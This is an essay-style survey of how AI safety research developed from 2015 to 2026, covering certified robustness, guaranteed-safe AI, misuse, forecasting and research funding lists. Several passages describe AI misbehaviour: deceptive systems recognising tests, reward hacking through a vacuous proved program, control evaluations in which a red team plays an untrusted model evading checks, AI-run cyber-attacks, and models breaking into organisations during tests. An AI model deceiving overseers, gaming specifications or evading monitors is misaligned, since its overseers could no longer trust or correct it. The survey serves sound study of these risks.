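Steinhardt helped prove one kind of contract for a neural network. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel too slightly for people to notice. Researchers had proposed many defences, but stronger attacks had broken many of them. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) wanted a guarantee against every attack of a given size, including those nobody had invented.

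Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for a wrong digit minus its score for the right one. The network prefers the right digit when $f(x)$ is negative. An attacker may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ to produce a new image $\tilde x$, and succeeds if $f(\tilde x)$ is positive. If $f$ were a simple weighted sum of the pixels, with weights $w_i$, the worst attack would push each pixel in the harmful direction, and

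$$f(\tilde x)\le f(x)+\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

In a neural network the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels, so the fixed weights give way to the gradient, which measures the effect of each pixel at a particular image. A safe bound uses the largest total effect at any image $z$ within the attacker's reach, $B_\epsilon(x)$:

$$f(\tilde x)\le f(x)+\epsilon\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x)}\lVert\nabla f(z)\rVert_1$$

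This maximum is too hard to compute exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues made the problem easier in two steps. First, they let each hidden unit respond with any slope between 0 and 1, even in combinations that no real image would produce. The resulting problem was similar to one known to be intractable, so they replaced it with a *semidefinite program*, which a computer can solve. Both steps can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. If this bound is below zero for every wrong digit, no attack of that size can change the network's answer.

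They then trained a network to classify digits correctly while keeping this bound low. It made 4.2 per cent errors on clean images. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a tenth of the range from black to white, a strong known attack raised the error to about 15 per cent, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack could raise it above 35 per cent, so the true worst case lies between the two.

Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had independently developed a different bound. The two groups compared their methods on networks of the same design:

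| Network | Error under a strong attack | Raghunathan and colleagues' bound | Kolter and Wong's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the first bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained for the second bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method gives a useful guarantee only for networks trained with it in mind. This supports the hope that developers can train networks to be easy to verify, much as programmers can write code that way. It also means the methods offer little help in checking a network that already exists.

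A small network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from one input $x$ shows where the slack comes from. Its output always equals $x$, so its slope is 1. Only one of its two units is active at a time, but a bound that treats the units as independent allows both to be active at once and gives a slope of 2. If ten such networks are chained, the true slope is still 1, but multiplying the bounds for each network gives $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

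Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which introduced a tighter method for networks of any depth. The method gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, analysed a version of the attack problem and proved that this kind of certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. The paper also explains why the certificate is usually too cautious for several layers.

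A second limit lies in the property being proved, and better mathematics would not remove it. The certificate covers attacks that change each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. Moving a white stroke one pixel to the side can change pixels at its edges by the whole range, and so can adding a bar to a seven. The guarantee excludes both, though either would leave the digit readable. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that a limit on pixel changes is only a stand-in for changes that people cannot notice. The certificate also does not guarantee that the unchanged answer is right, so the 35 per cent figure depends on human labels for the test images.

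### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much more ambitious plan for proofs. It argued that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious failure and a deceptive system might recognise the test. Its 17 authors included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. Like Steinhardt, they compared AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

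Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model is the main addition to work such as the digit certificate. Without one, researchers can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but people mostly care about the effects of those outputs, such as whether a robot's movement injures someone.

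Some of their proposed uses have fairly clear specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another is translating a program into a different language, where the old program largely serves as the specification because the new one should do the same thing. For other uses, the specification only restates the problem. A household robot's includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and a medical system's is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. These are reasonable goals, but a verifier cannot check them, just as it could not check "transcribe this correctly" in 2015.

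Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to specify, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could also choose something easier to measure than harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more.

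They also answer the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Their first answer is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that provably behaves safely in the model for $n$ steps will behave safely in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model has an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a flawless proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37 per cent. An error rate of one in a million raises that to 99.9 per cent, but someone would have to justify such a low rate for a model of hospitals or financial markets.

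Another answer is that an AI could only be dangerous if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every way of causing harm. The AI's own model might also be accurate but unreadable, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

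They suggest that a verifier could check a system against a range of things people might do, without predicting which they will choose. That works when the range is narrow. But if a pedestrian may step in front of a car at any moment, it may be impossible to prove the car safe unless it is parked.

Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. That is a good reason to build world models even where they are too rough for a strong guarantee, but it does not show that a strong guarantee is attainable for a general-purpose assistant.

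### ARIA's programme

The proposal already had public funding. David Dalrymple, its joint first author, was running the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical settings.

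The plan changed in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to fund specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA decided to focus on the tools themselves. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says it now also wants to demonstrate the tools on important cybersecurity problems.

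ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, after almost three years in charge. He is now a technical adviser. The programme still invites applications and reviews them in quarterly batches, but ARIA expects to fund few projects this way and may reject every application in a batch.

ARIA presents the change as a response to faster progress in AI. The move to cybersecurity has also made the programme more practical, because the field is well suited to verification. Software is already a formal object, and engineers can state many of its security properties precisely, including the low-level contracts that Steinhardt mentioned in 2015.

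### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, writing the proofs was a severe obstacle because it took highly specialised people a great deal of time. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could take over most of this work. AI agents did so in 2026 for two very large mathematical proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

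People do not have to read such proofs in order to trust them. Finding a proof is hard but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. What people do have to understand is the statement that the proof establishes. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy in this respect. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

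$$x^n+y^n=z^n\qquad\text{for any whole number } n>2$$

Mathematicians can agree on what a conjecture means centuries before anyone proves it. There is no comparably precise statement of what makes an assistant helpful or a transcript correct, so faster proofs do not help with Steinhardt's "major open challenge".

Making proofs easier to produce also makes a bad specification more dangerous. A human programmer who received the sorting specification without its second condition would probably notice the omission and sort the list anyway. An AI rewarded for any program with a valid proof might write one that returns only zeros. This would be reward hacking, and the proof could make people less likely to look for the fault.

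Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help write specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases in which two candidates disagree. For the two versions of the sorting rule, such a case would be the input 3, 1 with the output 0, 0. Someone who could not have written the rule can still see that this output is wrong. Judging concrete cases is much easier than writing logic, and people already do this when they compare a model's answers.

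Checking that a formal statement means what its author intended remains difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training method in which one model translates ordinary mathematical language into formal statements and another tries to prove them. The method treats a translation as correct if the formal statement can be proved and helps to prove other results as the informal one did. Mathematical results depend heavily on one another, so a wrong translation will often cause problems elsewhere. A definition of harm has no such network of results around it, so a faulty one might cause no visible problems until a system acted on it.

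### Contracts around a model

If a learned part cannot have a contract, the system that contains it sometimes can. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Sanjit Seshia and others on this idea. Nobody can define formally what it is to recognise a pedestrian, but engineers can define what it is for a car not to hit anything. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, brakes at a rate $a$ and takes a time $t$ to react. It can stop within a clear distance $d$ if

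$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

A self-driving car moving at 20 metres per second needs $10+40=50$ metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A simple program can keep a safe stopping distance by braking whenever the gap ahead gets too small, while a neural network does the rest of the driving. This is close to the reachability analysis that Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016.

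The weak point is $d$, which usually comes from a learned model. A braking rule would not have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash if the software had missed the truck and reported a clear road. Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they do not, but these monitors can also fail to detect a truck.

The same design works better where the surrounding software does not need to perceive anything. The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents keeps every change in a separate layer until the user accepts it. This is a proper contract that covers any change an agent makes to those files, whichever model runs the agent, so engineers can replace the model without rewriting the filesystem.

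The defect that Steinhardt described, in which changing one thing changes everything, is still easy to find in trained models. In a very clear example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it became broadly misaligned. Interpretability researchers can now identify small circuits in a trained model, but finding a circuit does not mean they can change it and know that the rest of the model will behave as before.

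Verification has therefore become a research program, though a small one compared with RLHF or interpretability, and it is most useful for ordinary software and for the safeguards that surround a model. Steinhardt also asked for a way to state broad real-world properties formally, and there has been little progress on that. Those safeguards now use some modular design, but learned models still lack the kind of contract that would let engineers treat them as separate parts.

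## Cyber-attacks, lost jobs and the study of risks in advance

Proving that a program meets its specification does not stop someone from specifying a harmful program. Steinhardt's fifth research direction, "strategic assessment and planning", covers dangers of this kind. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, he asked people to study specific risks before they arrived. His two examples were machine learning in cyber-attacks and "technology-driven unemployment", for which he also wanted useful policies. The five problems listed in 2016 concern accidents, so they include neither example.

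### Why the 2016 paper left misuse out

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on security, economics and policy, but set it aside. In a footnote, they distinguished *security*, as when a criminal fools someone else's face-recognition system, from *abuse*, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. They gave abuse a one-line question and a single reference, to an open letter on autonomous weapons.

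"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sought problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and accidents suit experiments because a researcher can state the intended task and measure how far the system departs from it. Deliberate misuse does not fit a scheme that sorts failures by where the design went wrong. When a thief's program works as planned, its objective, training and data may all be sound.

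The wish to avoid speculation explains less. Conn, who interviewed Amodei that summer, had watched four White House symposia on AI and noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Researchers like these would probably have accepted cyber-attacks and job losses as topics more readily than superintelligence.

The narrow scope gave machine-learning researchers problems they could start on with their own tools. But it also meant that most of the paper's remedies do nothing about misuse, and some could make it easier, because a model that does exactly what its user wants, with no side effects, is more useful to a criminal. The same skill can also cause both accidental and deliberate harm. Claude models broke into real organisations by mistake during Anthropic's 2026 tests, and a criminal would want that ability in order to break in deliberately.

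The authors stayed interested in the subject. In February 2018 Steinhardt, Amodei and 24 others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on digital, physical and political attacks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a list that Hendrycks and Carlini wrote with Steinhardt and Schulman, includes using machine learning to defend computer systems and to help officials anticipate events.

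### Attacks by small groups

Steinhardt imagined attackers taking over internet-connected devices such as cars and turning them into weapons, "leading to a decisive military advantage in a short span of time". He thought that "a small group of humans aided by AI technologies" could do this and that others would find it hard to detect in advance. In his August 2015 interview with Open Philanthropy, he said that a hacker who controls a fleet of self-driving cars might only be able to send them all the same command, whereas an AI could give each car its own part in a coordinated attack.

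His forecast about small groups has largely come true. A single attacker used AI agents to collect data from organisations in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes another case from November 2026. The AI system took thousands of logins in under six hours with hardly any human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

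Governments use these tools too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Anthropic's model, Claude, for 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did:

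| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The compilers regard 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed. They warn that they count published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose from 16 to 45 per cent in a year. That share depends less on the total number of reports, but journalists may prefer to write about autonomous attacks, which would inflate it.

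The prediction about physical devices has fared less well. A month after the essay, two security researchers took control of a Jeep on a motorway over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers did not use AI, and none of the AI-aided attacks described here turned vehicles into weapons. The closest are two successful attacks on operators of critical infrastructure in Switzerland. They are among five attacks using AI agents that the Swiss authorities have confirmed, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These attacks are serious, but far below the essay's threshold of material harm to a large fraction of humanity.

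Steinhardt also suggested that a team with few computers could "bootstrap" its way to more by building a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines. The largest botnet known in 2015 had contained 30 million computers. Botnets are still common, but they are poorly suited to running a large AI model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory. A hijacked router or camera has a tiny fraction of that, and home internet connections are too slow to make thousands of them work as one machine. The hackers in Anthropic's report used a commercial model instead.

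This also bears on his claim that AI would be very hard to control because it needs no particular raw material. The strongest models run in data centres on scarce chips, and most people use them through accounts that the developer can monitor and close. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by watching how customers used Claude, then banned the accounts. Steinhardt's claim holds better for models that anyone can download, because nobody can take back a copy.

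Steinhardt said little about how AI might help defenders. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each discovery helps whoever acts on it first, so the balance between attack and defence depends partly on how fast people install repairs.

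### The unemployment spike

Steinhardt worried that if AI automated many jobs "over a relatively short time period", governments might not have time to prepare, and "a large unemployment spike" could follow. He added that this could make societies less stable around the world.

Unemployment in the United States had not spiked by November 2026. It was 4.0 per cent, the lowest since January 2025, according to Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists had expected them to add 90,000, but monthly figures vary widely.

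The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall because people stop looking. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rate of 4.0 per cent means 6.8 million people. Adding the missing million to the unemployed would give

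$$\frac{6.8+1}{170+1}\approx 4.6\%$$

That is an upper limit on the effect, since retirements and the government's immigration crackdown explain much of the decline. Even 4.6 per cent would not be a spike.

Goldman Sachs has tried to count the losses more directly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical month, so the layoffs attributed to AI average around 0.3 per cent of the total. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, the worst month, but only 1,265 in October.

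The count can be too low or too high. It leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. Goldman's broader estimate, from June, was that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. But a company may also name AI as the cause because it sounds better than falling sales. Neither the count nor the unemployment rate can show how many people would have had jobs if AI had not improved.

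A national average can also hide damage to particular groups. Young technology workers now have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers as a whole. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's August finding that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

Goldman's economists think larger job losses are still to come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports their estimate that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers during the transition. They expect most of these losses to come during recessions, as they did for clerks, secretaries and machine operators in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020.

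The timing matters as much as the total. Suppose 9 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI and each takes six months to find another. Spread evenly over ten years, the losses keep about

$$0.9\%\text{ a year}\times 0.5\text{ years}=0.45\%$$

of workers unemployed at any time. If they all fall within one year of recession, the figure reaches 4.5 per cent, on top of the recession's other victims. Steinhardt's spike could therefore happen even if the technology itself spread gradually.

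Others doubt that job losses on this scale will happen. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI does more of the core tasks. Amodei predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, and the unemployment rate so far does not support his forecast.

### Weapons and delegated decisions

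Steinhardt feared small drones that would be "both cheap and hard to detect or defend against". In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired the Ukrainian parliament's defence and intelligence committee, estimated that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides of the war with Russia. People still steered most of these drones, so the figure supports his point about cheap remote warfare more than it supports his fears about autonomous weapons.

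Steinhardt's long-term worry about opaque systems was "a loss of sovereignty", in which governments and economies depend on systems that people can no longer follow or correct. Delegation to AI is spreading. A quarter of US business establishments now use it, according to census figures that Lichtenberg cites, and another 28 per cent expect to within six months. But the survey does not measure Steinhardt's concern, which was whether people could still step in if the AI made a mistake.

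### Forecasts with scores

Steinhardt's essay gives no dates or probabilities for these risks, so nobody can score its predictions exactly. He later took up forecasting, and in August 2021 his research group at Berkeley commissioned predictions that could be scored. They covered how well AI would do on four tests in June of each of the next four years, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

Contests of this kind often use a *proper scoring rule*, which rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe. One simple rule gives a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who believes the true chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

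$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Someone who believes in a 30 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school maths contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
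| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected the MATH score to pass 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. The result was partly due to luck, because Google published the record score on the day the forecasts closed. A day earlier the best score was about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters had considered a score near 50 per cent extremely unlikely, and their forecast for MMLU was also far too low. Progress was slower than forecast only on the one test of robustness.

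In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6 per cent, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to a result that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at his 66th. Both are close to the middle of his range, but a well-calibrated forecaster would land in the middle half of the range twice in a row only a quarter of the time, so two results are weak evidence of his skill. In his ranking of the groups, the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, while generalists with excellent records in other subjects did worse than AI experts.

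Forecasters still often underestimate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's mid-January predictions for the year. One was about the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that models would complete half the time. By early March, that prediction was clearly too low.

In 2022 Steinhardt hoped that AI would become better than people at forecasting and so help them prepare. That has partly happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with the best human generalists. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that bots on Metaculus are nearly as accurate as the site's combined public forecast but still less accurate than professional forecasters.

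### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A government cannot tell from a good forecast of a maths score when AI will help criminals. In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, an undated call for research proposals, Steinhardt asked researchers to track "specific risky capabilities such as deception, hacking, resource acquisition", and to look for early signs of them, since they might emerge suddenly as models grew. He had recommended thought experiments about advanced AI in 2015, but in this later call he listed them among the things that do not count as measurements.

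Beth Barnes, who contributed to the call, later founded METR. In a typical hacking test, evaluators build a simulated computer network, give the model a target and some tools, and record how far it gets. Since 2023, several leading developers have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to the results of such tests.

These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails at a task 20 times in a row. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as

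$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%$$

and at that rate an attacker who tried 50 times would almost certainly succeed. The model might also do better with different tools or instructions. And the tests carry risks of their own, as Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed.

Governments have taken up this work. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise threats such as cyber-attacks. In December 2025 the institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Reports of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose sharply in 2026. The tests had given some warning of this, although they don't measure what attackers will choose to do.

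The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, collects evidence of this kind for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, including jobs, so it includes both accidents and the subjects that the 2016 paper set aside.

Strategic assessment has become a research program, and capability testing is its most developed part. Research on unemployment has mostly become part of ordinary labour economics, where the measurements are still poor. The US Census Bureau broadened its question about business use of AI in November 2025, so earlier answers are not directly comparable with later ones. Steinhardt wanted policies ready before any spike in unemployment. Goldman Sachs expects AI to begin displacing workers on a larger scale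 in about a year.

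## Later problem lists and where researchers and money went

Steinhardt kept rethinking the list of problems after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He wrote an overview of alignment research in 2019, co-wrote a new problem list in 2021, and wrote a series of blog posts in 2022 on how to reason about future risks. Funders and governments have since published lists of their own. The work people did, as measured by counts of papers, staff and grants, differs from the work these lists call for.

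### Steinhardt's lists of 2019 and 2021

In the *AI Alignment Research Overview* (2019), Steinhardt wrote mainly about systems that may exceed people in many domains. He wanted ways to detect failures in advance, practical experience of which methods work, and a framework for combining many components safely in a very large engineering project. He also described four technical problems, whose names are much closer to the headings of 2016 than anything in his essay:

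- Scalable reward generation: producing good training signals for decisions that people find hard to evaluate.
- Reward learning: working out how the reward a system observes differs from the true one.
- Out-of-distribution robustness: behaving well on inputs very unlike the training data, or at least noticing that they are unfamiliar.
- Acting conservatively: choosing sensibly when it is unclear what to do.

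He connected the four using a standard model of a rational agent, which has beliefs $P$ and a utility function $U$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_P[U\mid a]$$

Unfamiliar inputs can make $P$ wrong, and poor training signals can make $U$ wrong. Acting conservatively means choosing $a$ well when either might be wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot is 95 per cent sure that a scrap of paper is rubbish. Throwing it away is worth 1 if the robot is right and $-100$ if it is wrong, so the expected value is $0.95-5=-4.05$ and the robot should leave the paper alone. At 99.5 per cent, the expected value is about $+0.5$ and the robot should throw it away. The decision depends on how reliable the robot's stated confidence is, and Steinhardt thought existing estimates of uncertainty were not good enough for such decisions.

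Two years later Steinhardt, Hendrycks and their co-authors described "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" as a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". The paper groups the problems under four headings. Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks, monitoring covers ways to spot hazards in a running model, and alignment covers objectives. The fourth, "external safety", which they later renamed "systemic safety", covers protecting an AI system's surroundings. It includes cyber-attacks and planning, which the 2016 paper had set aside.

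The 2021 list reused the Flash Crash, which Steinhardt had blamed on opacity, as an example of a failure to cope with rare events. Competition between developers, which the essay did not list as a risk, became one of the main reasons for starting safety work early. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes. They also had a new answer to the objection that it is too early to worry, arguing that flaws in safety methods take time to find. Their example was Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for years before one of them found the flaw.

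The test for including a problem had also changed. Amodei and colleagues had looked for problems that were ready for experiments. The 2021 list concentrates on problems that greater capability would make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder within the decade. Steinhardt did the same in his part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which named three such risks: reward hacking, under the name "objective hacking"; "competent misgeneralization", in which a system stays skilful in a new setting but uses its skill to do the wrong thing; and "intent misalignment", in which a model gives a worse answer than it could. For example, a coding assistant might write correct code for a professional and buggy code for a beginner, because it continues in the style of its input. This test favours deception and gaming over ordinary mistakes, many of which disappear as models improve.

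### Engineering and philosophy

The 2022 series *More Is Different for AI* is more about methods than problems. Steinhardt contrasted an engineering approach, in which people start from existing systems' failures and ask which will grow, with a philosophy approach, in which they reason about very advanced systems using thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser. Both groups worry about misaligned objectives, though engineers cite recommender systems and philosophers cite arguments like Bostrom's. They disagree more about unfamiliar data. Philosophers expect extra training data to solve this problem for self-driving cars, and worry about situations in which people could not supply the data even in principle.

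The series' distinction between engineering and philosophy resembles the essay's distinction between ordinary and extraordinary engineering, but it concerns what counts as evidence rather than how much precaution to take. Steinhardt wrote that he had begun mostly on the engineering side and had come to think that machine-learning researchers greatly underrated the philosophy side. Models change in kind as they grow, so some failures may have no present-day example and may develop too fast for researchers to wait for one. His largest disagreement with the philosophers was that he expected well-chosen experiments on current systems to reveal a lot about later ones. He had taken the same position in his conversation with Muehlhauser eight years earlier.

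### Lists from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months. FLI's first grant round, ten years earlier, totaled about $7 million over three years. The call named 21 research areas. The table shows where the problems from 2015 and 2016 appear in the call and in the two earlier lists.

| Problem in 2015 or 2016 | 2019 overview | 2021 list | 2025 call |
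|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile models, distributional shift | Out-of-distribution robustness | Robustness | No area of its own |
| Opaque models | Model probing | Part of monitoring | Seven areas |
| Monolithic models | System-building | Mention only | None |
| Value learning | Reward learning | Part of alignment | None |
| Weak supervision, scalable oversight | Scalable reward generation | Brief suggestions | Part of two areas |
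| Mis-optimization, reward hacking | Reward learning | "Proxy gaming" | Reward hacking of human oversight |
| Side effects | Acting conservatively, loosely | "Unintended consequences" | None |
| Safe exploration | Acting conservatively, loosely | A line on constraints and caution | None |
| Specification and verification | No main heading | A line on certificates | None |
| Cyber-attacks | No main heading | External safety | Jailbreaks, unlearning |
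| Unemployment, policy planning | No main heading | Forecasting and decisions | None |
| Capabilities that change too fast | No main heading | Emergent capabilities | Superintelligence, loosely |

Reward hacking is the only heading from 2016 that also appears by name in the 2025 call. A third of the call's 21 areas concern transparency. Many of the rest concern models that might deceive their developers, a subject with no heading in 2015 or 2016. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a longer guide to the areas, describes one of them, the *control evaluation*, as a game between two teams. The blue team designs a system for getting useful work out of a model it does not trust. The red team then takes the model's role and tries to do a specified harm before the blue team's checks catch it.

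The guide also explains why Open Philanthropy left out ordinary errors such as hallucinations and misunderstandings, which it expected to go away as models improved. It wanted "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy had separate calls for work on governance and on testing capabilities, so a blank in the last column does not always mean it was uninterested in the topic.

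Governments produced a broader list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July 2026, with chapters on assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. The development chapter covers specification, validation and verification. Those headings are closer to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's from January 2015 than to anything in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The new edition also covers misuse and real incidents, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, and has a companion volume on autonomous agents.

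### What became of safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems, yet none of the three later lists gives it a heading. Their paper described several established approaches. Engineers can train an agent to avoid the worst outcomes instead of maximising the average, or start it from human demonstrations. They can let it experiment only where it can recover from mistakes, such as by flying a quadcopter high above the ground, or let a trusted controller or a person veto risky actions. They can also do most of the exploring in simulation.

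Simulation is attractive because an agent can crash repeatedly without doing real damage, while in the real world small risks add up over many trials. An agent that needs a million real trials would have to keep the chance of disaster in each one near one in 100 million to hold the total risk to 1 per cent.

Much later work gives the agent a separate count of harm. It earns rewards $r_t$, incurs costs $c_t$, and has to solve

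$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted cost. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It spares the designer from guessing how many rewards one accident is worth, but the limit applies to an average. If bumping into a chair costs 1, injuring someone costs 100 and $d=1$ per trip, a delivery robot can stay within the limit while injuring someone on one trip in 100. The agent may also exceed the limit many times before it learns to respect it. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, much like the test suite that the 2016 paper had asked for. They proposed counting the costs an agent runs up during training as well as afterwards.

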